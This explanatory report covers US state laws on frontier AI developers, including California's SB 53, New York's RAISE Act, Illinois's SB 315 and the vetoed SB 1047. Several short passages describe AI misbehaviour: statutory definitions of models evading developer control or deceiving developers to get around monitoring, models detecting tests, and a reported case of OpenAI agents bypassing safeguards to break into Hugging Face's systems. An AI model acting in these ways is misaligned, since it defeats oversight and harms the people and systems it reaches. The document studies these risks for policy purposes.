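# State regulation of frontier AI developers: testing duties, enforcement and public computing power

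## What the state laws cover and how they came about

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law regulating frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies include OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents within a fixed time. Only Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an outside party. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

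### Frontier models and the companies that train them

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the model's output. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. It is only an indirect measure of danger, but lawmakers find it convenient because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts.

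All three statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A hundred thousand processors, each performing a million billion operations a second, would need about twelve days to do that many. The total includes the original training run and whatever the developer does to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks, so a system built only to play chess falls outside the laws however much compute its training uses. The wording comes from California's SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied it almost word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the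 California law in full.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), wrote that "a handful" of models met the computing threshold in July 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure, and therefore covers more models. President Biden had already used the states' figure for certain obligations in his 2023 executive order, which the federal government has since rescinded.

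The second threshold is company size. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a small laboratory in a high-revenue corporate group counts as large. Most of the duties apply to large developers, but a smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The main civil penalties in all three statutes apply only to large developers.

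California's legislators explained in the findings that they kept the bill's scope narrow to keep track of the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They noted that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

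Where a developer is headquartered matters little. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and Crowell & Moring reads all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state concerned, which in practice means every major developer in the world. New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that California has no such exemption for universities.

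### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The statutes use one definition of catastrophic risk, and it sets a high bar. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

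- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve harm that is both large enough and caused in one of the listed ways. A model that evades its developer's control does not pose a catastrophic risk under the statute if there is no prospect of harm on that scale. Nor does a long series of small, separate frauds that together cost a billion dollars. The definition also excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than another foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other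 software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and these are defined as four kinds of event. Three involve actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth, which can occur before anyone is hurt, is a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

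The duty to publish applies when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can evaluate the model does not count, and neither does using it inside the company. However, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

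### From SB 1047 to SB 315

California made the first serious attempt in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, led the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Models Act (SB 1047), which would have put binding safety duties on developers even before training began. The legislature passed it after a fierce public argument, recalled in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom asked for rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He then convened an expert panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025.

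Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which drew on the panel's report and dropped most of what had made SB 1047 contentious. A California State Assembly committee called the new bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor, relying on transparency to hold developers to account. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes what was dropped, including the yearly outside audits that Illinois later revived. The state Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September and offered it as a blueprint for other states. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. AI companies disagreed about the bill. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists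 Anthropic as an early supporter that would have preferred consistent federal rules. SB 53 also ordered a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. As passed, the bill forbade developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It defined large developers by their spending on compute ($100 million or more) rather than their revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. In a memorandum that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quotes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that she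 and the legislature had agreed on changes.

Hochul signed those changes on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, kept the law's name but repealed the December text and replaced it with an article modelled closely on SB 53. It removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former size. But New York kept a much shorter deadline for incident reports than California's, 72 hours against 15 days. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

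Illinois followed within months. Its Senate passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 on 22 May 2026, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. The House approved it unanimously on 27 May, as Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*. Dougherty (2026) wrote in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that all five senators who voted no were Republicans and that both OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill. The objections she recorded came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, whose representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements about AI safety without national standards.

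Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and said that Congress and the president ought to be passing something similar. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to register with the state from 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin on 1 January 2028.

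Supporters describe the three laws together as a de facto national standard. Dougherty reported that lawmakers estimate the three states hold about 20% of the country's population but account for some 40% of its AI market. A developer is unlikely to build one safety programme for those states and another for the rest. OpenAI's conduct lends this view some support. On the day of the Illinois House vote, the company released a voluntary governance framework expressly designed to fit the requirements of all three laws, according to Crowell & Moring.

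### Who administers the laws

Each state designates an agency to receive the reports and leaves lawsuits over the main duties to its attorney general. In California, developers send incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise coordinates the state's disaster response. Illinois similarly chose its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, but developers there must also report incidents directly to the attorney general.

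New York instead placed a new office, DIGIT, inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT can write detailed rules under the act and consider additional reporting requirements. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

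The table compares the laws' main terms. "Safety framework" means the published plan that the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". The deadlines apply to ordinary incident reports. If a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require it to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
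|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; transparency report; incident report within 15 days; whistleblower protections | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety framework; transparency report; incident report within 72 hours; registration | No | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Safety framework; transparency report; incident report within 72 hours; registration; whistleblower protections | Yes, every year | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

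The whistleblower protections bar a developer from silencing or punishing employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. New York's act has no such protections, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

None of the three laws sets a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model, and the main disagreement begins with whether they should. Advocates of binding duties want states to require safety tests and to make developers withhold models that prove too dangerous. Defenders of disclosure want developers to publish their own safety plans and results, and the state to hold them to what they publish. Opponents of state rules for developers reject both approaches, and many want Congress to set a single national policy.

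## The case for binding duties to test and to withhold unsafe models

Advocates of binding duties want frontier developers to follow a rule that governments already apply to aircraft and medicines. A company that profits from a dangerous product must test it before selling it, and may not sell it if the risk is unreasonable. The advocates want courts to be able to enforce this rule.

Four senior academics put this case to California's leaders in August 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the public cannot rely on voluntary promises when companies have "such massive incentives to do otherwise". They blamed self-regulation for the disasters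 at Boeing, and complained that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more rules than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

The four academics admitted that nobody knew exactly what the risks would be or when they would arrive, but they thought them probable and serious enough to justify testing. Some investors had called the risks science fiction. The academics replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies could still object, because they would have to pay for tests, audits and lawyers whether or not the danger was real.

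Bengio also argued that a developer that delays a release to test it properly loses ground to a rival that does not, and that a law binding both removes this disadvantage. Bengio (2024) wrote, "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework," in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, helped arrange. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, argued for it by asking his colleagues whether they would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags, according to Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*.

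### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, according to the enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 later kept the 10^26 figure, dropped the cost test and added a company revenue test.

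The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a human;
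- other grave harm to public safety of comparable severity.

The final item left the list open, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk in today's state laws is closed.

The duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and had to be able to promptly stop the training and shut down every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. It had to publish the protocol with limited redactions, put senior staff in charge of it, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

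The developer had further duties before releasing the model or using it for anything besides training, evaluation and legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release it or use it internally beyond those three purposes.

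The developer would have judged its own model and needed no official's approval to release it, so Bengio's complaint about companies grading their own homework applies to some extent to the bill he was defending. From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined the company's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed a yearly statement on the remaining dangers. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill's whistleblower protections, which the four academics singled out for praise, survived in SB 53.

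The largest penalties depended on the cost of training the model. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the market price of the training compute, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, regardless of the model's cost. A developer that skipped its tests without causing harm or an imminent threat would not have faced the percentage penalties, but the attorney general could still have asked a court to order it to comply.

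### What reasonable care asks of a developer

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. Broadly, a court asks what a sensible person in the defendant's position would have done, given how likely and how serious the harm was and how hard it was to prevent. SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging a developer:

- the quality of its safety protocol;
- whether it had followed the protocol faithfully;
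- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

All four were relevant but none was conclusive.

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model, and biologists test it before release. One group of volunteers uses the model to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen, while another group has only the internet. The volunteers with the model get much further. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a textbook, but this model adds substantial help beyond that. The developer would therefore have had to treat it as capable of materially enabling a critical harm.

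That finding alone would not have blocked the release. The developer could train the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers, or limit some biological functions to vetted laboratories. A careful developer would then repeat the test with the safeguards on and have skilled testers try to get around them. If the model no longer gives the dangerous help, even under those attempts, the developer has a good case for release. If the testers can still extract it without much trouble, the developer would have to withhold the model and could keep using it only for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

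If the company released the model anyway and somebody used it in an attack that killed many people, the company would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care, because it had ignored its own test result. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $20 million, and the attorney general could also seek damages.

A developer whose careful tests missed the danger is a harder case. It might well have met every duty that called for reasonable care, but the release ban had no such qualification and applied to any unreasonable risk. A court would have had to decide whether a risk that nobody could have detected was unreasonable. Bengio, Hinton and their co-signers wrote that the bill did not make companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for a catastrophe, so they presumably expected courts to read the ban narrowly.

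### How New York dropped its release ban

New York's legislators wrote a similar ban into the RAISE Act. The version they first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, either through a weapon of mass destruction or through model conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill was otherwise less strict than SB 1047, with no duties before training, no shutdown requirement and no yearly audit.

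It also limited a developer's responsibility for what other people do. If a human attacker caused the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the attack was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it through better design, security or safety protocols. In the biological weapon case, the test result would be strong evidence that the company could foresee misuse. It is much less clear that an attack was a *probable* consequence when perhaps one user in many millions would attempt it.

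Legislators lost the ban on releasing unsafe models in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. She opened with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back some stricter terms, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Assembly Member Alex Bores, the act's other main sponsor, still counted the result as a victory because it went beyond SB 53, which he called "merely a first step".

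The amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) does not prohibit developers from releasing a model, however high the risk, and the phrase "due care" appears only in its opening statement of intent. But a large developer must comply with its own safety framework, which has to explain how the developer reviews test results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The attorney general can sue a developer that does not comply.

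The amended act therefore treats the biological weapon case differently. It prohibits releasing a model that gives such help only if the developer's framework promises to withhold it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessment and the results, and must not mislead anyone about the danger.

### Objections to SB 1047 and the veto

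Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), trade groups warned that the bill would make California's technology sector stagnate.

One serious difficulty was the lack of agreed tests, since a ban on unreasonable risk is hard to obey if developers cannot measure the risk. SB 1047 required developers to consider guidance from the federal government's AI Safety Institute, but Newsom (2024) pointed out in his veto message that the institute was still writing it. Hochul later made a related complaint that the RAISE Act's obligations were not specific enough.

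Bengio answered that the bill deliberately let developers choose their own tests instead of prescribing methods. This would have spared them from official tests that soon went out of date, but they would not have known in advance where a court would draw the line. A whole industry can test badly, so comparing a developer with its rivals helps only if the rivals test well.

Opponents also objected to holding developers responsible for what other people do with a model. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, but it addressed an earlier draft. The enrolled bill required only reasonable care. A developer could still be sued over harm that its model had "materially enabled", even if a criminal carried out the act. There is a fair argument for this, since only the developer can test the model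 and add safeguards before the criminal gets access. But SB 1047 lacked detailed limits like New York's on responsibility for a human attacker's actions, and such limits would have improved the bill.

The objection about open releases is the hardest to answer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, alter and run the model without the developer's involvement. Democrats on the US House Science Committee opposed SB 1047 in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, arguing that openness promotes competition by giving small firms access to markets. Bengio replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, an exception written so that open developers could comply. He also said that openness is not always good. People were already using one open model to generate child sexual abuse material on a massive scale, against the developer's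 terms of use, and the developer could not take the model back.

Still, the bill would have made some open releases very difficult. The protocol had to describe how the developer's tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. In the biological weapon case, training the model to refuse would offer little protection if a user could easily undo it, so the developer might have had to keep the weights private. Bengio accepted that compliance would take real work for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. The argument was still going on in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic stated that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog (Willison (2026)).

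Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 for three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- It took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large model.
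- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

He did not reject state regulation in principle. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

Wiener responded to the veto the same day, saying that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said that the governor's office should have raised its concerns while the bill could still be amended. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought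 that Newsom had made the bill sound more burdensome than it was. He wrote that it mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

Newsom's first reason has some merit. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year, but the statute would still have set the minimum training cost, so the agency could not have extended the rules to cheap specialised models. However, the same criticism applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, because it also leaves out smaller models.

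His second reason fits these dangers poorly. The setting matters a great deal when a system screens job applicants or patients, but a general chatbot that can help with a biological weapon is dangerous wherever the wrong person can use it.

The third reason was the strongest, because neither side could show in 2024 how quickly dangerous capabilities would arrive. But it does not settle the matter in Newsom's favor. Requiring developers to test models would also help collect the missing evidence, and the academics argued that the state should not wait until the evidence was complete.

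### The call for a pacing agreement in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many supporters of stronger controls had shifted their focus from individual model releases to the overall pace of AI development. On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

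On 3 September, the lawmakers behind the three state laws went further. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and outside parties could verify their compliance. Wiener signed, as did Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen, legislators who had led the Illinois law. They wanted developers to work together until progress on safety had overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

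*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, attributes the call to two events. New reports had described how OpenAI's agents bypassed their safeguards and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was also introducing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability.

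A pacing agreement could slow the training of dangerous models, which a release ban does not do. SB 1047 would have let a developer keep training and evaluating a model that was too dangerous to release, subject to the bill's security and shutdown duties. A pacing agreement could also slow all participants at once, which would address Bengio's worry about careful companies losing ground to careless ones.

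The lawmakers described such coordination as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They added that it should not replace state, federal or international action, and that AI was probably advancing faster than governments could respond. But they named no verifier, no measure of when safety had caught up and no penalty for a company that withdrew. After the veto in 2024, Wiener complained that nobody can enforce the industry's voluntary promises and that they "rarely work out well for the public". Independent verification would make a pacing agreement easier to trust than an ordinary corporate promise, but his criticism would still apply unless the agreement was backed by law.

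## The case for published safety plans and reports

SB 53 rests on the view that nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model well enough to write the tests into law. On this view, the state should make developers say publicly how they test their models and what they found, and penalise them if they lie or break their commitments. This is a weaker rule than advocates of binding duties want, and some of the companies it regulates support it.

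### The working group's reasoning

The fullest argument for disclosure came from the expert panel that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The panel's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any particular bill. But legislators cited it in the findings of SB 53, and the law includes several of its recommendations.

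The group thought the science of testing was immature, and Bommasani and colleagues called current techniques "nascent and ad hoc". A test for help with biological weapons has to measure how much a model adds to what a person can already do, but developers had no common standard for measuring this. A model's scores on exams written for humans were a poor guide to its abilities in real use. Models could also often detect that they were being tested, so a developer might underestimate the harm a model would do after release.

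The group also thought the danger was growing. It cited evidence that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Lawmakers therefore faced what the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, calls an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but lawmakers who wait for better evidence may act too late.

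Disclosure rules let states act while the evidence is still limited. When developers publish their methods and results, outside researchers can compare them and point out weak tests, and legislators can write better rules. The group preferred publication to private reports because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and governments have few staff to look for it.

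Bommasani and colleagues praised California's building codes, which are detailed enough to limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and observed that builders still put up homes every day. But those codes were based on a great deal of trial and error. Frontier AI developers have far less experience to draw on, and a statute that named today's tests could keep them in use after researchers had found better ones.

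Developers were not publishing enough on their own. The group relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for safeguards, and 15% for how people were using the models and with what effect.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that a company with private knowledge of a product's dangers has a financial reason to keep quiet, and that an early duty to disclose can prevent decades of harm and litigation. They cited tobacco companies, which confirmed through their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. They also cited ExxonMobil, whose researchers projected global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. They took care not to accuse AI companies of similar motives.

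But the tobacco case also shows the limits of disclosure, because the companies confused the public even after independent scientists had published strong evidence. The group therefore called its approach "trust but verify", and wanted outside experts to check what developers said. It recommended a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for independent researchers who test a model in good faith. Many developers' terms of service prohibit such research, and researchers who do it anyway risk losing access or being sued.

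SB 53 has no safe harbour, and legislators removed its audit requirement before passing it. Its whistleblower protections and incident reports offer some verification, but the state still depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it.

SB 1047 named no specific tests, so the immaturity of testing is also a weaker argument against it than against a statute that does. But SB 1047 would have left courts to decide how much risk was unreasonable, while under SB 53 a court can usually decide the easier question of whether a company did what it said it would do. This is an advantage of disclosure, although it lets the company set its own standard.

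### Support from Anthropic and others

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. According to KQED, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of the earlier bill that developers would have found it "too rigid" to comply with "all these precise tests", which would soon have gone out of date. His objection is puzzling, because the final version of that bill prescribed no tests.

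Anthropic's argument about competition is more persuasive. Like Bengio in his defence of SB 1047, Anthropic worried that competition would put careful companies at a disadvantage, and it warned that developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programmes. Wiener likewise presented SB 53 as a way to turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into a common legal standard, according to a California Senate press release.

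A company that already meets a standard gives up little by asking the state to impose it on everyone. But Anthropic also asked for more than the bill required. It wanted developers to provide more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to have the power to update the rules as the technology changed.

Some critics of SB 1047 also supported the new bill. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill for its "respect for technical reality" and its restraint, according to AiNews.

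That restraint was partly the result of bargaining. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final version requires them to describe how they "approach" a list of topics. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this simplification among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped the requirement that developers publish their assessments of risks from internal use.

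### One developer's path through SB 53

Suppose a company called Calder had $2 billion in revenue last year and is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Calder is a large frontier developer, so all the disclosure duties in SB 53 as enacted apply to it (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

Calder must first write a safety framework, publish it prominently on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

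- using national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
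- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting unreleased model weights against theft and tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

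Calder has to address every topic, but it largely decides what to say. For biological weapons, it might set its threshold at the point where a model helps science graduates with no laboratory experience through most of the steps to make a dangerous pathogen. It might promise to withhold any model that reaches the threshold until its safeguards work. Or it might choose a much higher threshold and promise only that senior managers will discuss the results. Both versions would probably satisfy the statute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, without setting a standard for the explanation.

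Calder must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a rival releases a stronger model, and Calder raises its biological threshold so that it can release its own. The statute allows this without anyone's agreement, as long as Calder publicly explains the change.

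#### Releasing the model

Calder must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model, and must do the same for a substantially modified version of an existing model. The report must include basic information that even a small frontier developer has to provide: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

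As a large developer, Calder must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include these summaries in a system card or model card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

The statute requires little information about outside evaluators. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how long evaluators had access to a model, how deeply they could examine it, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could reveal. Without those details, readers can easily mistake a brief paid exercise for an independent safety check. Calder could probably satisfy the statute by naming two outside groups and summarising what they tested, or by reporting that no outsiders took part.

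Suppose Calder's tests show that the model has reached its biological threshold. If the company promised to withhold such a model, releasing it would violate its framework, and the attorney general could sue for a civil penalty. If the company promised only a discussion among managers, it can hold the discussion, publish a summary of the result and release the model the same day. No official has to read the report first. SB 53 requires a developer to keep its own promises, but does not itself prescribe any test or forbid any release.

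The working group wanted more openness about how developers obtain their training data and how people use the finished models. SB 53 leaves training data to a separate California law, signed in 2024. It does not require developers to report on use after release, the area in which they were most secretive according to the transparency index, but they must report critical safety incidents.

#### Redactions and false statements

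Calder may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must say what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the full version for five years.

For example, Calder could publish the finding that its model gives substantial help with a pathogen but withhold the instructions the model produced. It would be much harder to justify redacting the finding merely because it was embarrassing. But Calder first decides what to redact, and the law does not require it to routinely send the unredacted version to the state.

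Under the false-statement rule, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The rule extends beyond the required documents, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post. If Calder's chief executive told a newspaper that the company had completed its biological tests when it had skipped half of them, the attorney general would have a strong case.

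The rule does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception late in the bill's passage. Suppose Calder tests its model competently, finds no serious biological risk and says so, and a university team later uses a new technique to get dangerous instructions from the model. Calder was wrong, but it probably did not break the law. The exception is fair to honest developers, but it also gives developers considerable room for error, because unreliable tests make it hard to judge whether a claim about risk is reasonable.

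### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's and Illinois's laws closely follow California's and require the same two documents from large developers, a framework and a transparency report. A developer can therefore write one of each for all three states, although the duties start on different dates.

More importantly, New York's DIGIT office can write detailed rules. California has no office with this power over frameworks and transparency reports. Its Department of Technology will review the law's main definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York is therefore closer to what Anthropic wanted, and could ask for more informative reports without passing a new law. This would help only if the office has staff who understand the tests.

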